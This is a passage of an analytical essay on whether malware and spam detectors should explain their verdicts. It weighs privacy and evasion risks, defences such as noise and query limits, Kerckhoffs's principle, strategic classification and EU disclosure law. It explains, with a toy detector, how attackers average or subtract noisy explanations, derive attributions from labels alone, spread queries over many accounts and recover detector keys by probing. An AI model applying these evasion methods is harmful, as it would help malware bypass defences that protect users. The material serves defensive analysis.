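Many defences add fresh random noise to each explanation. Suppose the toy service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every attribution. A's true attribution is 1.6 and B's is 0.9, a gap of 0.7. The difference between the two noisy values has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, so the true gap is about half a standard deviation. B will appear above A in 31 per cent of reports.

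An attacker can submit the same file again and average the replies. After $n$ reports, the gap measured in standard deviations is

$$\frac{0.7\,\sqrt n}{\sqrt 2}$$

After 100 reports, the gap between A and B is about 5 standard deviations, and the chance of seeing them in the wrong order is less than one in a million. To keep the gap at half a standard deviation after 100 reports, the vendor would need ten times as much noise. An honest analyst, who reads only one report, would then wrongly see B above A 48 per cent of the time, so the noise would harm the analyst more than the attacker.

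Averaging 100 reports would be wasted effort against the toy detector, because an attacker using labels alone needs only four submissions on average. Against a real detector, averaging the same number of reports would make the attributions of thousands of features more precise at once.

The usual response is to fix the noise for each input. The vendor can generate it from a secret key and the file's feature vector, so repeated requests return the same noise and reveal nothing new. But the attacker can make near-duplicates that differ in some unimportant detail and therefore get different noise. The toy detector has only 16 possible vectors, and even these are enough to undo much of the protection. The attacker averages A's attribution over the eight files that have A, then subtracts the average over the eight that don't. The difference estimates A's weight of 2.0 with a standard deviation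 of 0.5. A detector with thousands of features allows almost unlimited near-duplicates.

Giving similar files the same noise is worse, because an attacker can cancel the noise by subtracting one explanation from another. For (1,1,0,1) and (0,1,0,1), the subtraction leaves A's exact weight. It is safer for the vendor to return one stored explanation for a whole group of similar files. The attacker then learns nothing by comparing files within the group, but an honest user may get an explanation that is wrong for his file.

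XRand resists simple averaging because the vendor chooses the swaps once and keeps them, so averaging more explanations produces the same false ranking. An attacker could still discover the deception by changing a supposedly important feature and watching the detector's score.

### Clipping, masking and coarser settings

Ben Hmida and colleagues tested ways to reduce membership leakage from 15 explanation methods, on classifiers for three image datasets. When a method had adjustable settings, they searched for values that leaked less. For SHAP, this meant dividing the image into fewer, larger regions, which makes the explanation coarser. For methods without adjustable settings, they clipped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added noise.

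They report that these changes reduced leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3 per cent. The reductions in their main table are somewhat larger, from 54 to 100 per cent. With SHAP, the share of training images identified fell from 5.0 per cent to zero on CIFAR-10, and from 28.8 to 0.3 per cent on a set of traffic signs. The 3.3 per cent figure matches the average loss across only the eight combinations of method and dataset that became less useful, the worst of them by 8.4 per cent. Most of the others improved on the same measure.

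That measure is stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It's a reasonable test of hardening but a poor test of usefulness, since an explanation that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable and leak nothing. Adding noise to gradient maps of the traffic signs made the maps score as 88 per cent less sensitive to changes in the image, but not necessarily more informative. Nobody has shown that these explanations would be only 3.3 per cent less useful to an analyst.

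The researchers also tuned the settings against one attack. A different attack, or the same one retrained on the altered explanations, might recover some of the leakage.

For comparison, they trained the classifiers with differential privacy, which reduced the models' performance by between 2.5 and 10 per cent. For several explanation methods, their own changes left less leakage than differential privacy did, and required no retraining. But the comparison used privacy budgets of 8 to 10. Ignoring $\delta$, a budget of 8 only guarantees that an attacker's true-positive rate is at most $e^8$, or about 2,981, times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it doesn't limit the attacker.

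### Private counterfactuals

In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) applied differential privacy to the network that generates counterfactuals and left the classifier unchanged. While training the generator, they limited how much any one record could change it and added noise to each step. They then let an attacker submit random points and train a copy of the classifier on the replies.

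On data about credit applicants, a copy trained on 50 to 200 ordinary counterfactuals agreed with the target 83 to 87 per cent of the time. With private counterfactuals, agreement fell to between 60 and 75 per cent. The next table gives the ranges for all query budgets from 50 to 1,000, and how much each counterfactual raised the probability of the desired outcome on average.

| Data | Agreement, no counterfactuals | Agreement, private counterfactuals | Increase, ordinary | Increase, private |
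|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applicants | 57–79% | 60–83% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| House prices | 59–75% | 59–68% | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Private counterfactuals gave the attacker almost nothing beyond what he could learn from the predictions. But on two of the three datasets they moved the prediction much less, and a counterfactual that doesn't change the verdict explains very little. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't report how many changed the verdict. They measured quality on the attacker's random points, so the loss of quality for a real applicant is unknown.

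Differential privacy protects the generator's training records, but the experiment measured how well someone could copy the classifier. Copying may have become harder mainly because the counterfactuals were worse. The researchers also don't report a value of $\varepsilon$, so readers can't judge how strong the formal privacy guarantee is.

### Defences that left an opening

Visibly changing an explanation may make no difference to an attack. In *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023) used explanations to help copy image classifiers. According to Oksuz and colleagues, altering the explanations with a simple FGSM-style perturbation changed the copy's accuracy by 0.65 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on pictures of house numbers. The perturbed explanations evidently still contained most of the information needed to copy the classifiers.

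MemGuard had a different weakness, which is that it disguises membership by altering the model's confidence scores but does not change the explanations. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues tried their membership attack on photographs, described earlier, against MemGuard. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with four common explanation methods. A vendor has to test all the outputs it releases together, because an attacker will use whichever one leaks most, or combine several.

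### Query limits and delay

A query limit works only if the vendor can tell who is sending the queries. Aïvodji and colleagues' copy of a census classifier reached a fidelity of about 93 per cent with 1,000 counterfactual queries. If each account can request ten explanations a day, an attacker with 100 accounts can make that many queries in one day instead of the 100 days a single account would need, and each account looks like an ordinary customer's. Detection systems such as PRADA, which look for signs of model extraction in the queries themselves, have the same difficulty when the attacker spreads a small number of queries over many identities.

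Limits on explanation requests work better where accounts are expensive. A vendor that counts requests per paying organisation forces an attacker to buy more licences, whereas a portal that accepts any email address barely slows him down. A shared limit for all users would stop him, but he could use up the allowance and leave honest customers without explanations. The more each explanation reveals, the lower the limit has to be. The toy detector's full attributions, for example, reveal its weights after two requests.

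Delaying explanations helps mainly against evasion. If a malware author has to wait a week for each explanation, the vendor may have retrained the detector by the time it arrives. But if verdicts still arrive immediately, he can keep testing variants without explanations. A week's delay is usually acceptable for an engineer but too long for an analyst in the middle of an incident.

### Explanations that nobody released

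None of these controls affects an attacker who makes his own explanations. Suppose the toy service returns only labels. The attacker submits all eight versions of his file that keep A and finds that only the one with B, C and D all changed is labeled benign. He then applies the Shapley formula, with each change as a player and a benign verdict as a profit of 1. This gives each change a credit of 1/3, an attribution the vendor never computed.

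The attacker doesn't need a surrogate for this file, since he found the evasion while collecting the labels. It may help with his next file, and he can generate as many explanations as he likes from a surrogate trained on many labels. In another image study led by Yan, which Oksuz and colleagues review, attackers who derived their own explanations got part of the advantage that the real ones give.

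A vendor can slow attackers down by returning labels instead of scores and by limiting submissions. It still has to return the label, because that is what customers are buying. If the detector runs on the customer's computer, the vendor may not see the submissions.

### What to give four recipients

Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Allana and colleagues that recommends giving people different explanations depending on their role. The table below shows one way to do this for the toy sample. The last column is the number of submissions an attacker in each position would need.

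| Recipient | What to release | For the toy sample | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineer | Everything, including weights and reference data | All weights and attributions | 1 |
| Customer's analyst | The main reasons for suspicion, with evidence from the file | A strong, B moderate | 2.5 on average |
| Sender of a blocked file | The harmful behaviour, and a way to request a review | "Encrypts documents" | 4 on average |
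| Anonymous portal user | The verdict | "Malicious" | 4 on average |

The engineer has to find shortcuts and backdoors, which is harder if the explanations contain noise or leave out features. Hiding the model's weights would protect nothing because the engineer already has access to the model. The risk is that someone steals the reports or misuses the access, so the right safeguards are access logs, encryption and short retention rather than vaguer explanations.

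The analyst has to decide whether an alert is real, often quickly. He needs to see where A and B appear in the file, but he doesn't need A's exact attribution of 1.6. The report should list the reference files the explainer used, since that choice can rank D first, and it should note that smaller factors also contributed. A malicious employee could use the analyst's view to avoid a submission or two, but this helps him little if he can already scan files freely. The analyst's reports also describe the customer's files, so the customer should control who can read the reports and how long they are kept.

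The sender might be a malware author or an honest developer. Naming the harmful behaviour is a good compromise because the malware author already knows about it and can't remove it, while the developer of a backup tool can explain why his program encrypts documents. But this works only when that behaviour was the real reason for the verdict. The honest installer from an earlier section has B and D but not A, so it would be false to tell its developer that it encrypts documents. The vendor should offer him a review by a person, and tell him about B after verifying his identity. The sender of a blocked email should get neither the score nor the words that raised it, because the Proof Pudding researchers used this kind of information.

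Anonymous portal users can easily open new accounts, and the vendor knows nothing about them. They also have the most to gain from explanations, since they want to submit as few files as possible. The portal can still describe what a file does, as long as it bases the description on the file and not on the classifier.

One person may belong to several of these groups, for example by buying a licence and also using the portal. Each less detailed version of an explanation should therefore contain only information already in the more detailed one. If the vendor gave each group its own noisy copy of the same attributions, anyone with access to several copies could average them to reduce the noise.

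## Secrecy, transparency and Kerckhoffs's principle

A vendor that shows its engineers more than it shows the public is relying on a kind of secrecy that security engineers have long distrusted. They call it "security by obscurity" when a product is safe only as long as nobody finds out how it works. Their criticism goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. If the principle applied directly to detectors, vendors could explain every verdict to everyone without losing any security.

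### From a military cipher to a malware detector

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published "La Cryptographie Militaire", which set out six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Claude Shannon later reframed this as "The enemy knows the system being used" (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). An army that issues one cipher to thousands of soldiers has to expect the enemy to capture a copy, but it can still protect the key, which is short and easy to replace.

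Applied to detectors, the argument for openness runs like this:

1. A security system should hold when attackers know everything about it except its key.
2. Attackers will sooner or later learn how any deployed detector works.
3. Hiding how a detector works therefore gives no real protection.
4. Explaining its verdicts therefore costs nothing.

Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the design, but it doesn't tell them to reveal it. Hall and colleagues stress that the security community's principles don't require anyone to disclose every detail of a system. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, likewise objects that advocates of disclosure have never recommended disclosing everything. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what it does.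 They object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates a false sense of safety and keeps outsiders from finding mistakes.

The argument also confuses what a detector should withstand with what it does withstand. Explanations wouldn't help attackers evade a detector that stopped even those who knew everything about it. But attackers with full access evaded most of the detectors in the experiments described earlier. Those detectors fail Kerckhoffs's test, and some of their protection comes from what attackers don't yet know. For example, an attacker who knows the toy detector's weights evades it on the first submission, while one who sees only labels needs four on average. This weakness is a good reason to build a better detector, but publishing the current detector's weights would only remove the three extra submissions.

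### Detectors that attackers can already study

There is good evidence that attackers will learn how a detector works. Many products run at least part of the detector on the customer's computer, where anyone with a licence can take the software apart. If the classifier runs in the cloud, the vendor can keep the parameters secret and limit queries, but the Kaspersky and Proof Pudding exercises showed that outsiders can still build a useful copy.

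In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced that they had bypassed the machine-learning malware detector made by Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought. By studying the product, they had found a single change that disguised many unrelated malicious files. They reported that it worked on nearly 90 per cent of the 384 files they tried. Cylance confirmed the problem within days but disputed that the bypass was universal. It said it had changed the product to recognise this kind of tampering and had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

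The researchers didn't need the vendor to publish an explanation, so keeping explanations private would not have stopped them. The case also illustrates what Hall and colleagues call the "many eyes" argument, that a system improves when more people can examine it. Outsiders found a weakness that the vendor's tests had missed, and the vendor fixed it. But the benefit depends on who looks first and how quickly the vendor responds. Nobody knows whether criminals had found the same weakness earlier, or how much sooner they would have found it if the product had listed the features behind each verdict.

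SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter, is a detector with almost no secrets. It applies hundreds of tests to a message, adds up their scores, and by default treats a total of 5 or more as spam. The tests and their standard scores are public, and the filter can write the names of the matching tests into the message's headers. Since the total is a simple sum, this list exactly explains the verdict. A spammer can install the program and check a message before sending it.

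The filter is still useful because rewording a message doesn't defeat all of its tests. Some look up the sending machine in lists of known spam sources, and others check whether many people have reported the same message. A spammer who knows about these tests still has to find a new machine or vary his messages to pass them. An installation can also learn from its own users' mail which words are typical of spam. Its word statistics differ from those of other installations, so the spammer's test copy may give a different total.

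SpamAssassin shows that a detector can publish its rules and still be worth running. But there is no secret version to compare it with, so we can't tell whether publication has made it less effective. Spammers have probably learned from its public tests to avoid the mistakes that are easiest to fix, and a filter that catches only careless spammers is less useful than its score on old messages suggests.

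### Looking for a detector's key

A cipher can be public because its key is secret, so the comparison with detectors depends on whether they have something like a key. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) argues that the distinction between a key and an algorithm is less obvious than it sounds, since computers store programs as data too. According to the paper, practitioners usually mean that reverse engineering is easy and breaking a cipher is hard. By that standard, a secret works as a key only if it remains hard to find for someone who knows everything else about the system and can watch it operate.

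A detector's parameters make a poor secret key, even though the vendor can replace them by retraining. Retraining on millions of files takes far more work than changing a key. A new cipher key also makes knowledge of the old one useless for new messages, but an old evasion may survive retraining because the new detector learns from much the same files and so resembles the old one. Suppose the toy detector's weights change from 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 and 0.5 to 2.1, 1.4, −0.9 and 0.6, with the same bias of −1.5. The evasion (1,0,1,0) now has a logit of −0.3 instead of −0.5, so it still passes.

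Another option is randomization. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes systems that pick one of several trained classifiers for each decision, or change how much weight each classifier gets. In simulated attacks, changing the weights made evasion harder. The paper objects that such methods conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle because they rely on obscurity. This objection seems too strict when the choice is made afresh each time, because an attacker who knows the whole scheme still can't predict the next choice.

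Random choice is weak because the attacker can try again. The same paper describes a filter that returns the correct answer with a probability of only 0.8, to confuse attackers. A spammer who sends ten unaltered copies of a message then has an 89 per cent chance that at least one gets through, and the filter wrongly blocks one legitimate message in five. Choosing among several good classifiers reduces accuracy less, but the attacker can look for a file that fools them all.

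Researchers have also tried to build detectors with an explicit key. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed applying Kerckhoffs's principle to intrusion detection, and Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) developed the idea into a keyed intrusion detection system, *KIDS*. KIDS learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. It was designed to stop mimicry attacks, in which an attacker pads malicious traffic with normal-looking content. It divides each packet's content into words, and the key is the set of characters that separate them.

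The text "user=anna&id=7" splits into the words "user", "anna", "id" and "7" if the separators are "=" and "&". If they are "n" and "i", the words are "user=a", "a&" and "d=7". An attacker who doesn't know the separators can't tell which words have to look normal. The method can be public, and each installation can choose its own separators as the secret key.

Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, showed that an attacker who can send test traffic and learn how the system responds can recover the key with a small number of queries. The large number of possible keys gives little protection. The key is a set of separators chosen from the 256 possible byte values, so there are $2^{256}$ possible keys, as many as for a strong modern cipher. But if the responses let the attacker test one value at a time, he needs at most 256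 tests.

A cipher is designed so that a nearly correct key gives no sign of being close. A detector's secrets can't be protected as thoroughly, because it has to treat similar inputs similarly to recognise new attacks. Explanations would make the problem worse. If KIDS listed the unusual words behind an alert, the attacker could see where each word ended and identify the separators.

Adding a secret key to a detector can weaken it if an attacker learns the key. *Randomized anagram revisited* examines Anagram, a detector that uses a secret mask to decide how it processes packet contents. An attacker who could interact with the system for a short time recovered the mask, and knowing it made evasion easier than it would have been without any randomisation. The paper offers a simple countermeasure to the recovery attack.

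*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies a related rule, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of open design, to machine learning. It describes the security gains from a secret design as "quite limited". This fits the evidence from copied detectors and recovered keys, but limited gains can still be worth having if attackers must repeatedly spend effort to overcome the secrecy.

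### The value of delay

A cipher may have to protect a message for decades, while a malware detector can be useful even if attackers eventually evade every version. Suppose a vendor retrains every seven days and each new version defeats the previous evasion. With explanations, an attacker finds a new evasion after one day and can use it for six. Without them, he needs five days and can use it for two. If he infects 1,000 computers a day, withholding explanations prevents 4,000 infections a week. But if his evasions survive retraining, withholding explanations delays him only once, by four days.

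Swire's *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004) contrasts the computer-security slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the military slogan "loose lips sink ships", each of which can be right in its own setting. The paper it announces, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004), tries to identify when secrecy helps by comparing how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Secrecy loses value when attackers can strike many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. It keeps more value when the defender can change the defence between attacks.

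Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model semi-mathematical because it rates these factors as high or low instead of assigning numbers. One factor, $L$, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy greatly helps the defender in surveillance, presumably because people who don't know they are being watched learn nothing from it.

For detectors, $L$ depends on what happens after the verdict. If a scanner blocks a file at once, the attacker learns something from every attempt and can easily repeat the test, so the scanner's secrets won't last long. He learns much less from a network monitor that silently alerts an analyst, so secrecy about its rules could remain useful for months. Sending the attacker an explanation raises $L$ in both cases, but more for the silent monitor, because he would otherwise not even know that it had detected him. Withholding explanations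 can still be worthwhile for the blocking scanner, because the example of weekly retraining shows that even a secret that lasts only a few days can prevent a lot of damage.

Swire concluded that computer security doesn't logically have to differ from physical security. Dave Aitel disagreed, pointing out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone breaks into their computer. His objection matters for any vendor that relies on secrecy to delay attackers. A successful evasion produces a benign verdict, so the vendor may not know when its secret has stopped working. It could still be counting on five days of protection after attackers have reduced the delay to one.

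Vendors may also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to attackers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes the desire to improve security from the desire to gain a competitive advantage, for example by protecting trade secrets. A vendor that refuses to explain a verdict "for security reasons" may mainly want to hide its features from rivals. Customers should ask which attack the secrecy is meant to hinder, because the vendor can test a claim about evasion.

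### When secrecy hurts the classifier's owner

Some formal results suggest that hiding a classifier can make it less accurate. They come from the study of strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, introduced with a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier $f$. Contestant, who stands for the people being classified, sees it and may change each input $x$ to a new input:

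$$\Delta_f(x)=\arg\max_{y}\,\bigl[f(y)-c(x,y)\bigr]$$

The classifier returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and $c(x,y)$ is the cost of changing $x$ to $y$. Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it makes the change only if the cost is less than 2. Jury wants its verdict to match the true label of the original input. Since Jury knows the cost function, it can predict the changes and choose a classifier that allows for them.

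Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and everyone with at least 6 deserves acceptance. Applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 2 points to get in. If Jury publishes a threshold of 6, undeserving applicants with scores between 4 and 6 will raise them and be accepted. If it publishes a threshold of 8, all the deserving applicants will reach it and nobody else will. Every verdict is then correct, but deserving applicants with scores between 6 and 8 have to raise them to get in.

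Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for choosing a nearly optimal classifier when costs are separable, meaning that $c(x,y)=\max\{0,\,c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$ for some functions $c_1$ and $c_2$. This holds, for example, when the cost of a change is the difference between two prices. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks, but also say that some classifiers may need it to perform well.

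They tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, with costs that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose. For example, removing a link to malware was expensive because the link was the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the cost estimates were wrong. The test shows the value of planning for informed spammers, but it doesn't compare a published classifier with a secret one.

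Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, made that comparison. In their model, the owner uses a classifier designed for informed users but keeps it secret, so users have to guess it from the decisions other people received. Their guess is $\hat f$, and the price of opacity is the extra error this causes:

$$\mathrm{POP}=\Pr\bigl[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\bigr]-\Pr\bigl[h(x)\neq f(\Delta_f(x))\bigr]$$

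Here $h(x)$ is the correct decision. Suppose the threshold in the earlier example is 8 but applicants believe it is 7. Deserving applicants with scores between 6 and 7 raise them to 7, and those between 7 and 8 see no need to change. Jury rejects both groups, who make up 20 per cent of all applicants. If applicants believe the threshold is 9, those between 6 and 7 think they can't reach it and give up, and the error is 10 per cent. When applicants knew the threshold, the error was zero.

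Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises a classifier's error whenever the share of people whose outcome depends on knowing the classifier exceeds twice the error of the published version. They also tested the model on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The requests were real, but the researchers simulated how applicants would change six features, such as available credit, and used the site's risk grades as the correct labels. Secrecy raised the error by about 9 percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few other decisions, and by about 4 points when each could learn from 4,096.

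Later work both strengthens and weakens the case for openness. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past classifiers because they can't see the current one. Hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case bound on the owner's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets the weighting. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is ten times larger. However, *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds cases where revealing only part of the classifier is best, as when a lender says only that it ignores collateral.

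*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies an owner who publishes a set of possible classifiers and secretly uses one of them. In the paper's example, an employer announces that an interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms, so applicants who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both. In general, neither full disclosure nor full secrecy is best. Hiding information improves accuracy when it mainly discourages undeserving people from adapting, and reduces accuracy when it mainly discourages deserving people.

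### Whether malware authors fit the model

In the loan example, secrecy does harm because honest applicants also change their behaviour and guess wrongly. Most honest developers don't redesign their programs to suit a malware detector. Suppose, then, that the same scores measure how harmless a program looks, that programs scoring 6 or more really are harmless, and that only malware authors adapt:

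| Threshold | What malware authors do | Malware accepted | Honest programs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, published | Raise scores between 4 and 6 | 20% | 0% |
| 7, published | Raise scores between 5 and 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 8, published | Cannot reach it | 0% | 20% |
| 6, secret | Believe it is 7 and aim for that | 10% | 0% |
| 6, secret | Know too little to adapt | 0% | 0% |

Every published threshold from 6 to 8 gives a total error of 20 per cent of all programs, because raising it blocks one honest program for each malicious one it stops. Secrecy now reduces the error, and a published threshold no longer gives a perfect result, since that result depended on honest people adapting too.

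This follows from Ghalme and colleagues' own proof that everyone whose outcome depends on whether they know the classifier is accepted when it is public and rejected when it is secret. Secrecy can therefore add errors only by rejecting people who deserved acceptance. If honest developers don't adapt, secrecy doesn't change their results, and the price of opacity for a given detector is zero or negative. Some honest developers adapt, especially after a detector has blocked their software, so the price of opacity could be positive for them, but they are probably a small share of the people whose files a detector scans.

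Malware authors also have less reason for caution than the loan applicants in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, who change their features only if every possible classifier would then accept them. A malware author can send out several variants, each designed for a different classifier, and needs only one to pass. Announcing a set of possible detectors would therefore deter malware authors less than it deters applicants. The model also assumes that the classifier's owner knows how hard each change is to make, whereas a vendor can only guess how hard it is for a particular criminal to rewrite part of a program.

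In these models, one benefit of openness is that the owner can predict how people will respond. A vendor can get much of this benefit without publishing anything by following Kerckhoffs's principle and training and testing its detector against an imaginary attacker who knows everything.

### Testing against an informed attacker

In machine learning, the principle has become a rule for evaluating defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as in the adaptive attacks described earlier. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can replace it easily and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. The separators in KIDS are easy to replace, but attackers can extract them with queries. The weights of a large detector are hard to replace and hard to protect from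 such extraction.

A vendor can use the same kind of test to measure how much it depends on secrecy. It gives one team the complete detector and another team only the labels, allows both the same number of submissions, and compares their success rates. If the first team makes the best use of what it knows, the difference is the most that explanations could add to an attacker's success rate. On the toy detector with one submission, the first team always succeeds and the second succeeds one time in seven, so explanations could help a lot. With seven submissions, both teams always succeed, so explanations can't increase the success rate.

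A small difference between the teams' results can mean that both failed or that both succeeded. If both failed, the vendor can explain verdicts without much risk of evasion. If both succeeded, the detector needs repair whatever the vendor publishes. A large difference means that the vendor is relying on obscurity, so it has reason to withhold detailed explanations while it works on a detector that needs less secrecy.

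Some of that reliance may be impossible to remove. Hall and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Disclosing what an AI system measures can make the system less useful, and they know of no good parallel in security research. A cipher works as well after publication as before, but a detector that relies on traits malware tends to have, such as an unusual compiler, loses accuracy when malware authors learn to avoid them. A vendor could use only traits that malware needs, but it would then miss attacks that the weaker clues would have revealed.

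### Explanation as a legal duty

Vendors can't always decide for themselves how much to disclose. Pachl and colleagues say that two European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, encourage companies to adopt explanation methods.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the conflict between explanations and trade secrets in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated check had rated her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the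 information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

This duty covers automated decisions that use personal data and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Blocking a malicious file will rarely count, but automatically closing a person's email account because a filter classified her messages as phishing might. In that case, the ruling would let an authority examine the detector without the same details being given to everyone who asks.

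Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and some police work, but not malware or phishing detection. The right also excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, so it doesn't seem to cover ordinary security detectors. It could cover a product that monitors employees for signs of data theft, because the list includes systems for monitoring workers' behaviour. An employee dismissed partly because of such a product's output might be able to demand the main reasons for the dismissal.
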